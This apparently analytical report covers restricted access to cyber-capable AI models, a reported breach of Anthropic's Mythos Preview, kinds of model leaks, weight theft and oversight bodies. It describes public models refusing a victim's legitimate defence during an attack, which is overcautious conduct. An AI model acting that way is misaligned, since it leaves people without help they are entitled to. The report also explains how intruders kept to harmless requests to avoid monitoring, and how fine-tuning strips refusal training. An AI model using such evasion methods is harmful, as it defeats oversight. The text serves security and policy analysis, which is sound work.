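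For other requirements, Anthropic takes the applicant's word. An organisation applying for Red Team Access attests that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices, and an in-house team confirms that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. These statements could be false, either because the applicant keeps poor records or because it lies. Anthropic can withdraw access over a violation, but only if it notices the violation.

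OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra generally but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would get access to the restricted abilities first, followed by members of the Daybreak Blue programme. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

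By late November the programme had two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue members on several models, but does so on Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval. Even after approval, reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them, which follows the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults.

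Ordinary customers can use Astra under these rules, as well as Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos. A criminal who wants the restricted abilities can therefore either obtain an approved account or jailbreak the public version. Stricter vetting only makes the first harder. Mythos Preview had no public version to jailbreak in April, so protection depended entirely on who could access the model.

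### What defenders did with the time

The best argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. A model that finds software flaws is equally useful to attackers and defenders, but defenders need more time to act on what it finds. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model has written a working exploit, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, test it and get users to install it. If both receive the model on the same day, attackers can strike while defenders are still testing their patches. Giving defenders the model months earlier lets them remove some of the flaws before attackers start looking.

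Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Freely downloadable models may take a different amount of time to catch up. Anthropic itself released Fable 5 to the public only 63 days after Glasswing began, and from then on the head start also depended on Fable 5's classifiers.

Companies that fix their own code have made the best use of the time. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic and its partners together found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, but the update gives no total of those the partners fixed.

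Anthropic withheld details of unpatched flaws, as coordinated disclosure requires. The usual wait is 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. For some flaws Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document that hides its contents but lets the author prove later that the document has not changed. The hashes prove that Anthropic had written something by April, but nobody can judge what it wrote until it releases the details.

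Open-source software has done much worse. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical. If that second rate holds for the rest, there are nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 of these flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

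Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90 days had not yet passed and that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. It also acknowledged a shortage of people. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch. By then, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings. Its ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard gave 421. Even the higher figure is 1.6% of the findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, but readers can check his counts against the ledger.

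The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 disclosed flaws by 22 May. If that figure and the later 421 count the same thing, maintainers patched a little over 20 flaws a week in between. At that pace, fixing the 3,900 serious ones would take more than three years. The estimate is rough, and the pace may have improved since, but a head start of 6 to 12 months would be far too short.

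Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, so the backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. But Garrity also found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Someone else had presumably found those flaws first, and an attacker could also find a flaw while its report waits in the queue.

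OpenAI has tried sending patches along with its reports. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, its project with the security firm Trail of Bits identified 858 issues in 41 open-source projects and produced 263 patches. Maintainers accepted 143 of them, or one for every six issues. The comparison with Anthropic is loose, because OpenAI covered far fewer projects and reports its own results, but supplying a tested patch reduces the work left to volunteers.

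Some of the same benefit came from a model that anyone could use. Anthropic reported that business customers had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, and said they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. Defenders like these benefit from early access to a stronger model because they can act on what it finds. Understaffed open-source projects need money and people to write patches more than they need early notice of many more flaws.

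### The Mythos Preview breach

Citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported on 21 April that outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed much less, as this table shows.

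| | What Bloomberg reported | What Anthropic confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether outsiders got in | A handful did, on 7 April, and they had used the model regularly since | It was investigating a report that they had |
| How they got in | A contractor's access and a guessed web address | The report concerned one of its outside vendors' systems |
| What else they reached | The group claimed access to other unreleased models | It had no evidence of access beyond the vendor's system or of any effect on its core systems |
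| What they did | Simple tasks, not cyberattacks | Nothing |

A live demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access that day, but weaker evidence that it had got in two weeks earlier. Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, but its investigation was still under way. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, notes that it was unclear which vendor was involved.

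The group belonged to a private Discord chat channel whose members look for unreleased AI models. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group combined the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI startup. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the group's knowledge of Anthropic's naming formats to that leak, which began with a compromised open-source tool. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that an unprotected database had revealed the existence of Mythos before its launch.

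The web address was obscurity, and a leak at another company was enough to give away the pattern behind it.

The contractor's credentials were a real control, and that control failed. An account is meant to give one person access for one purpose, but this one reportedly gave several people access for a purpose nobody had approved. It is unclear from the reports how this happened. If the contractor had no permission to use Mythos, the system should have refused the request even at the correct address, but it apparently checked only that the account was valid. If the contractor did have permission, the software may have worked as designed, and the failure was in trusting that person and not noticing that others were using the account.

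For the first possibility, the developer should check every request against the list for that model, which is the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. For the second, the developer needs credentials that are hard to share, such as hardware passkeys, and a way to detect sharing. The Next Web describes the incident as exploiting a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and a vendor's controls, which is compatible with either possibility.

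### How the risk grows with the list

The more organisations a developer admits, the more likely one of them is to let an outsider in. As an illustration with an invented figure, suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance of doing so in a year and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Organisations admitted | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
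|---|---|
| 40 | 33% |
| 200 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Glasswing had roughly 200 members after its expansion in June. To keep the total chance of a leak at 10%, the developer would need each member's risk to be about 1 in 1,900. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need such models, and no plausible amount of vetting could prevent every leak among so many.

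The number of people with access matters at least as much as the number of organisations. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the admitted companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". If 40 organisations have 100 users each, and each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting someone in, the chance that at least one does so is the same 33%. Limiting each organisation to 25 users, as Anthropic does in its top tier, would reduce that chance to about 10%.

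Real leaks are not independent. If all 40 organisations used the same contractor and could only fail together, the chance of any leak would be 1% instead of 33%, but a leak would compromise all of them. Most cases fall between these extremes. The Mercor leak, for example, reportedly revealed naming habits that could have helped outsiders look for any of Anthropic's models.

The calculation is also too optimistic because attackers can look for the organisation with the weakest security and, if they fail there, try the next one. It leaves out the developer's own suppliers too. The Mythos group reportedly got in through a contractor that worked for Anthropic, so counting only Glasswing members would have missed that route.

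The formula gives the chance that a leak ever happens, not how much harm it does. If 40 organisations each have a 1% chance of a leak per year, the developer should expect 0.4 leaks a year. If the developer notices each leak after two weeks, outsiders have access for an average of 5.6 days a year. If noticing takes six months, they have access for about 73 days. Monitoring therefore reduces the harm even when it cannot make leaks less frequent, because the developer can revoke access sooner.

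Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to let it keep data for monitoring, except organisations that already have an exemption. It also limits API keys, the codes software uses to log in, to seven days, and is replacing them altogether. A stolen key therefore works for a week at most, after which the thief needs another.

A restricted model ought to be easier to monitor than a public one. Only approved people should be using it, so the developer can treat a request from anyone else as a breach, even a request to build a website. But if monitoring software only searches for dangerous requests, it will miss intruders who make only harmless ones. According to Tom's Hardware, the group kept to simple tasks for this reason. Anthropic did not say in its published statement whether its monitoring had detected anything in the two weeks before Bloomberg's report.

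Cancelling an account does not take back what the model has already produced. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning. An outsider making the same request would need one night, so detection within two weeks would have been far too slow to stop a group that wanted exploits.

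### Who gets in, and who decides

Glasswing's first partners were mostly very large companies, and critics object that restricted access will make them larger. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. A small firm that loses a contract because its rival has Mythos has a reasonable complaint, even if the rival uses the model responsibly.

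The developers reply, in part, that large companies maintain code on which everyone else depends, so fixing it also protects many people outside Glasswing. Anthropic also offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. Individuals have been able to apply for Anthropic's lowest tier since October, and the company aims to decide within two days. These measures reduce the advantage of large organisations but do not remove it, because the higher tiers are still closed to individuals.

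Some defenders with a strong claim to access were left out at first. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* relays an Axios report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical infrastructure in the United States, had no access in April, although the National Security Agency was already using the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a June report by the Financial Times that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. A developer can invite such defenders later, but each week of delay shortens their head start.

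Defenders outside the programmes also have to deal with the public models' refusals. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead. The safeguards could not distinguish the victim from an attacker, and this delayed the victim's response. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates as a common problem for defenders and reports that OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model in August. That helps those who apply before they are attacked, but even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is slow for a company with intruders already in its network.

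Vetting also gives the developer and its government considerable discretion. In October Anthropic listed reasons for turning an organisation down, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access and the possibility that it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible criteria for preventing diversion. But a foreign hospital network or power company that wants the top tier depends on a review in which the US government takes part, and June's suspension showed that its access could end suddenly.

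A remaining objection is that restricted access is good marketing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Less than five months later, OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities on grounds similar to Anthropic's, and Forlini reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical revenue stream. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He gave no data for the denial, though he also complained that Anthropic had withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

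A company can profit from a restriction that also protects people, so its revenue does not mean the restriction is only for show. A better test is whether defenders fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, so the gap between 202 and 421 in Anthropic's own counts matters. Garrity could find the gap because Anthropic published its ledger, but Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice in more than three months.

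Neither company has published a full list of who has access. This secrecy gives some protection, because an attacker could use such a list to look for a weak organisation. The protection is weak, though, because Anthropic named its launch partners and thousands of employees know that their employer has access. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing whether access goes to the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people or to the best customers. A developer could publish how many organisations it had admitted and refused in each sector and country without naming any of them.

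## What a leak changes

An AI developer can end an intruder's access to a restricted model by cancelling the login. Most other leaks cannot be undone, although some do little damage. News that a company has "leaked its AI" may refer to a draft announcement or to the model itself.

### Eight kinds of leak

The table sorts leaks by what escapes. The speeds are rough, because only a few cases are well documented.

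| What escapes | Can the developer undo it? | How fast does it spread? | Which safeguards still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and announcements | No, but they stop being secret at launch anyway | Hours, through the press | All of them |
| System prompt | Yes, by rewriting it in minutes | Hours | All, unless the prompt held a password or an off switch |
| Source code | In part, by fixing the flaws it reveals | Hours | Those that run on the developer's servers |
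| A safeguard's design | Slowly, by rebuilding the safeguard | As fast as any document | The other layers, and this one if it is robust |
| Jailbreak technique | Usually, in days or weeks | Hours, once someone publishes it | Account checks, monitoring and bans |
| Login credentials | Yes, in minutes, once the developer notices | Slowly, because wide sharing attracts attention | Whatever filters and monitoring cover that account |
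| Training methods | No | In a single conversation | All those around the developer's own model, none around a rival's |
| Weights | No | Hours if the thief posts them, otherwise perhaps never | Only what training built into the model |

After most of these leaks, the model still runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests and close accounts. The developer can't do this with stolen weights or with rival models built using stolen methods, because those run on someone else's machines.

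A leak of one secret can expose others. Leaked source code, for example, sometimes includes passwords, which the developer must revoke immediately, whatever it does about the code.

There is little direct evidence about leaked safeguard designs. The closest to a measurement is the test of MELON, a prompt-injection defence. MELON was already weak, and a leak of its design would have made it somewhat weaker.

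### Two accidents in March 2026

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* on 26 March that close to 3,000 unpublished files from Anthropic's website were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, which is the opposite of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Most of the files seemed to be discarded images and logos, but there were also a draft blog post about an unreleased model and plans for a private retreat for chief executives. Anthropic fixed the problem after Fortune pointed it out, and blamed human error.

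The draft named the model as Claude Mythos. Anthropic then confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was testing the model with early customers and considered it "a step change" in performance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 12 days later, so the leak spoiled a surprise and caused some embarrassment, but it didn't weaken any safeguard. People who hunt for unreleased models did learn from the leak that there was one worth finding. However, reports on the group that gained access to Mythos Preview in April trace the group's knowledge of Anthropic's web addresses to a leak at another company.

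Nolan also points out that AI coding tools make such files easier to find, because the tools can write scripts that scan a whole collection and pick out naming patterns a person might miss. An unlisted address therefore probably offers less protection than it did a few years ago.

The second accident came within a week. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on customers' own computers, so anyone could already download the program. Software companies normally scramble the code before publishing such programs. According to *Inside Claude Code*, version 2.1.88 also included a file that could be used to unscramble it. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the file on 31 March and posted about it on X. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that people had copied the complete code to several public repositories within hours.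 Anthropic promptly withdrew the package, but by then users had made more than 40,000 copies.

The leak consisted of about 500,000 lines of code for the "harness", the software that surrounds the model, connects it to other tools and supplies some of its guardrails. It did not include the weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Competitors were the clearest beneficiaries, and VentureBeat thought they would learn most from the way the code manages an AI agent's memory during long sessions.

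Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, quotes a more serious worry from Roy Paz of LayerX Security, who thought details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers work around its safeguards. He was not describing an actual attack. Attackers could already get at the guardrails that run on a customer's computer by studying the program there for as long as they needed, so the leak saved them time. Refusal training and the classifiers and monitoring on Anthropic's servers remained in place.

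Anthropic had exposed an early version of Claude Code in a similar way in February 2025. Paz suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the usual release checks. Anthropic denied this, but if its denial is accurate, the file passed the usual checks.

### Logins and training methods

Leaked logins are easy to revoke but can be hard to notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it on models outside their assigned work. This appears to be the Mythos Preview breach that Bloomberg reported in April. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was accessible for about two of them. After an outside tip, Anthropic contained the problem in 90 minutes, which was less than 1% of the time that Mythos Preview was exposed. Anthropic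 could therefore have shortened the exposure much more by detecting the breach earlier than by responding faster.

Mythos Preview was also running on that route without classifiers to block dangerous biology. A stolen login normally leaves the filters in place, but this one gave access to a version with fewer of them. Developers often need such versions for testing and labelling, and the accounts that can reach them deserve the closest monitoring. According to Anthropic's report on the incident, nobody took weights or customer data.

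Training methods are harder to guard than logins, and they cannot be revoked. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways an outsider could learn the techniques that make one company's models better than another's. Some techniques fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, and a visitor could pick one up by glancing at a screen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology.

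A stolen method does harm more slowly than a stolen model, because the recipient still needs data and computing power to train a model with it. But once rivals have learned the method, the developer cannot undo the leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete method. Kerckhoffs's principle is not an argument against keeping methods secret, just as it is not an argument against keeping weights secret.

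### Why leaked weights are different

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and thinks a later leak from the French company Mistral arguably counts as another. It does not cite LLaMA for any damage that followed. LLaMA was much weaker than today's models, so we can infer little from the lack of a famous disaster in 2023 about what would happen if Mythos 5 leaked.

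Meta had relied on an approval list, like the ones that now protect restricted models. But its approved users received the model files themselves, while Glasswing's members received only access to a model. Once one of Meta's users had passed the files on, cancelling that person's approval would not have contained the leak.

Stealing weights saves a rival almost the whole cost of a model. RAND quotes an estimate of $78 million for the computing to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run it. At those prices, the cost of training would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND expects that to be easier to steal and thinks the weights might reveal it.

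The thief also escapes the developer's filters and monitoring. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could discover this use and ban the accounts partly because Claude runs on systems the company oversees. The same people could have used a downloaded model without anyone knowing.

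A stolen model keeps its refusal training, but the thief can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. This costs very little compared with the original training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo the existing techniques for making a model resist such tampering. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity, told CBS News that safeguards on models with public weights are "effectively meaningless".

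Competitors can also copy part of a model without stealing the file, by training their own model on large numbers of its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies it accuses of copying its models. The accusation comes from a competitor, but if it is true, this kind of leak is easier to contain than a theft of weights and harder to reverse than a leaked login. Anthropic can stop the copying by closing the accounts, but it cannot take back what the other company's model has already learned.

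### Safeguards inside the weights

Only a safeguard that is part of the weights can survive their theft, and it also has to survive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that earlier techniques failed because they hid a model's dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, so a little more training brought it back. The researchers tried not teaching the model that knowledge in the first place.

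O'Brien and colleagues made a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, and searched their training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. The stricter version of the filter removed every match, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version had a small classifier review some of the matches and restore the harmless ones. The filtering needed less than 1% of the computing used for training. They then trained several models from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on all of it.

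The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects, and on one type of test they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology quickly disabled Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated every time, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subjects.

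The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour (an assumed price), that is about $100 in computing, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred training steps can easily run thousands more. They think the real obstacle will be getting good training text. The documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and that material was deliberately kept fairly harmless. Dangerous material would require rarer expertise to produce, although nobody knows how much material an attacker would need.

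Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it as well as any other model. Adding Circuit Breakers helped, but none of the defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They reply that a person who can find the right passage can also read it without the model. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but a weaker one for a long project in which the model has to combine and explain many documents.

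The researchers had hoped to improve on filtering by adding false biology to the training data, so that the model would learn wrong information as well as lack the correct information. The false data didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The researchers suspect it made the model familiar enough with biology to guess well on multiple-choice tests.

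These results come from models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than the ones developers worry about, and from quizzes about facts, not laboratory work. A larger model might be able to infer some of the filtered material from the science that remains. O'Brien and colleagues also expect filtering to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. Filtering would probably be hard to apply to hacking, because the ability to find flaws in programs is so close to the ability to write programs.

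O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer of hosted models could filter dangerous material out of the training data and keep it in a separate library that only trusted users' sessions could consult. Someone who stole the weights would then have to steal the library too to get that material.

### Measuring the damage

A rough way to compare leaks is to multiply the harm they make possible each month by the time they last:

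extra damage = h × t,

where h is the harm per month beyond what attackers could do with public tools, and t is the number of months until the developer closes the leak or public tools catch up, whichever comes first.

For a login or a jailbreak, the developer usually determines t. Outsiders had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, or 0.5 months. Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 bypass within three weeks, or about 0.7 months. Nobody can take back leaked weights, so t depends on how soon an equally good model with freely downloadable weights appears. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks.

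The harm figures in this table are invented.

| Leak | Harm per month (h) | Months (t) | Extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, revoked after two weeks | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Jailbreak, repaired after three weeks | 6 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Stolen weights of a new model | 10 | 4 to 7 | 40 to 70 |

Stolen weights get the highest value of h because their user faces no filters or monitoring. Even if all three leaks did equal harm each month, the weights would do 8 to 14 times as much damage as the login because they remain useful for longer. When h is zero, how long a leak remains useful does not matter. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything the Fable 5 bypass achieved, that bypass did almost no extra damage, however long the repair took.

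The thief's advantage also depends on when the theft happens, because the lag starts at the closed model's release. If the lag is four months, someone who steals a model three months after its release has a one-month advantage, while someone who steals it six months before release has a ten-month advantage. Unreleased models therefore need the strongest protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reaches the same conclusion from the fact that companies keep safeguard-free versions for their own research.

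Multiplying h by t probably overstates the damage, because public tools catch up gradually. If h shrinks to zero at a steady rate as they do, the total is h × t / 2, or 20 to 35 for the weights in the table. A careless reading of the formula could also understate the damage if the thief posts the weights online, by treating them as a public tool and setting t to zero. The comparison has to be with the tools that the public would have had without the leak.

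For rare disasters, h can only be an average. A leak that creates a 1% chance each month of a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm has an h of 10, the same as a leak that does 10 units of harm every month. A government would probably not treat the two alike, though insurers might.

Both estimates of the lag have limits. Epoch's index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single figure, which can hide that open models are close behind in some subjects and far behind in others. The institute's estimate covers cyber tasks but not biology. Both estimates describe past models, and test scores are only loosely related to what a criminal can do with a model.

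More recent estimates of the lag differ. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) uses Epoch's index to put the historical lag of the best Chinese models, which are also the best open ones, at six months to a year. He adds that by some measurements two of the newest, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, compete with closed models on some tasks. Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, but accepts that it trails the best closed models overall. With a lag of twelve months, the damage from the stolen weights in the table would be 120.

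The lag also depends on what developers of open models do. If many of them filtered dangerous biology from their training data, public tools would catch up more slowly in that subject. Everyone would be safer from open models, but weights stolen from a company that had not filtered its data would stay valuable for longer.

A theft adds less damage when the lag is short, which is sometimes used as an argument for worrying less about theft, but the damage is smaller only because everybody will soon have the same ability, with no filters. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July that acknowledged "real and distinct risks" in open models but urged governments not to prohibit them, partly because defenders need capable models too. Measuring the damage a leak adds cannot settle whether to prohibit open models, because it leaves out their benefits and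 the harm they do without any leak.

### How well developers guard their weights

Nobody can repair a leak of weights, so preventing one matters more than preventing any other leak in the table. The usual reference is RAND's 2024 report, whose researchers interviewed 32 experts. The report sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. It also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the firm of one of the report's co-authors.

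| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who make opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies when the target is a top priority |

Each level is a small threat model, so a company that claims SL3 is also saying whom it does not expect to stop.

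The best-known American developers seem to be at about SL3. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below that level. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises the report, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says Reuters could not verify the ratings. Earlier that year, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had independently put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

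Neither company's reply contradicted the rating. Anthropic agreed that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced the company's own standard for Claude Opus 4. The standard aims to keep outsiders from stealing the weights, but its "level 3" belongs to a different scale from RAND's, and the two are easy to confuse.

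Anthropic has adopted some measures that go further. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes an SL4 control that lets computers run only programs on an approved list. The report also describes limits on how fast data can leave the network, although Anthropic enforces these in the network rather than in the hardware, as SL4 requires.

Limits on outgoing data suit weights particularly well because the files are so large. RAND puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes. If a model takes up two terabytes and the network lets out no more than one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy all of it, which gives staff time to notice. Like a limit on requests, this limit still works if the company announces it. It would not protect a training method, which might fit in an email.

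RAND also recommends that companies stop giving staff and software direct access to the weights where they don't need it. Most work requires only the model's answers, which a restricted interface can supply without letting anyone read the weights. Keeping complete copies in fewer places also gives the company less to defend.

SL5 is still mostly a plan. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand the world's most capable attackers. It assumes these attackers' expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The standard is public, so a data centre that followed it would have to stay secure against spies who had read it.

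The obstacles are mainly cost and inconvenience. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protecting training methods at the highest levels of security could require isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some measures might also take years to prepare and need government support. A company that adopts them early will develop its models more slowly than competitors that do not, while much of the benefit goes to people a stolen model would have harmed.

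## What oversight bodies add

Much of the benefit of good security goes to people outside the developer, so the developer has a reason to spend too little on it and to overstate how well its safeguards work. Outside oversight can correct this, but only if the overseers can act when they disagree with the developer.

### Four powers

A body that oversees a developer needs access to the system, including the logs, safeguards and unreleased models that customers never see. It also needs to be able to choose its own tests and publish its findings without the developer's consent. Either the body or a regulator acting on its findings needs the power to stop a release or penalise the developer. If any of these powers is missing, the developer can exploit the gap and use the oversight to reassure people without being properly held to account.

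| Missing power | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Seeing the system | Show only the parts that work well |
| Choosing the tests | Steer the body towards tests the model will pass |
| Publishing freely | Announce good results and keep bad ones private |
| Stopping or penalising | Accept a bad result and release the model anyway |

Selective publication misleads people even if every assessor is honest. Suppose that half of all models are safe, and that an assessor correctly judges 90% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones. If a single assessor approves a model, the chance that it is safe is 90%. Now suppose the developer hires four assessors, whose errors are independent, and publishes only one favourable report if it gets any. An unsafe model gets at least one approval 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time, and a safe model almost always does. The chance that an approved model is safe falls to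 about 74%, but a reader who knows of only one report will still think it is 90%. If developers had to announce every assessment before it began, readers would at least notice that three reports were never published.

It also matters who pays and appoints the body. An assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client, and a company that appoints its own assessors can avoid the strict ones. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, avoids part of this problem. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. A developer can still decline to invite METR back.

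### Who holds these powers

The table shows to what extent the main bodies and schemes had these powers in December 2026. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce.

| Body or scheme | Sees the system? | Chooses its tests? | Publishes without consent? | Can stop or penalise? | Who pays or appoints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety boards | Yes | Can ask for tests | No | Yes, if company rules allow it | The company |
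| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Selected models, data and staff | Within an agreed scope | In part | No | OpenAI chooses them |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Employee-level access promised | Terms not settled | Terms not settled | No | Anthropic pays one; METR takes no fee |
| CAISI and UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with each developer | Largely | Some results | No | Governments |
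| Illinois audits (from 2028) | Through a compulsory audit | Only to check compliance | The developer publishes a summary | Not the auditor | The developer |
| European Commission | Can demand access | Yes | Within confidentiality rules | Yes | The EU |
| White House accord | Each company decides | Each company decides | No such right | No | The company |

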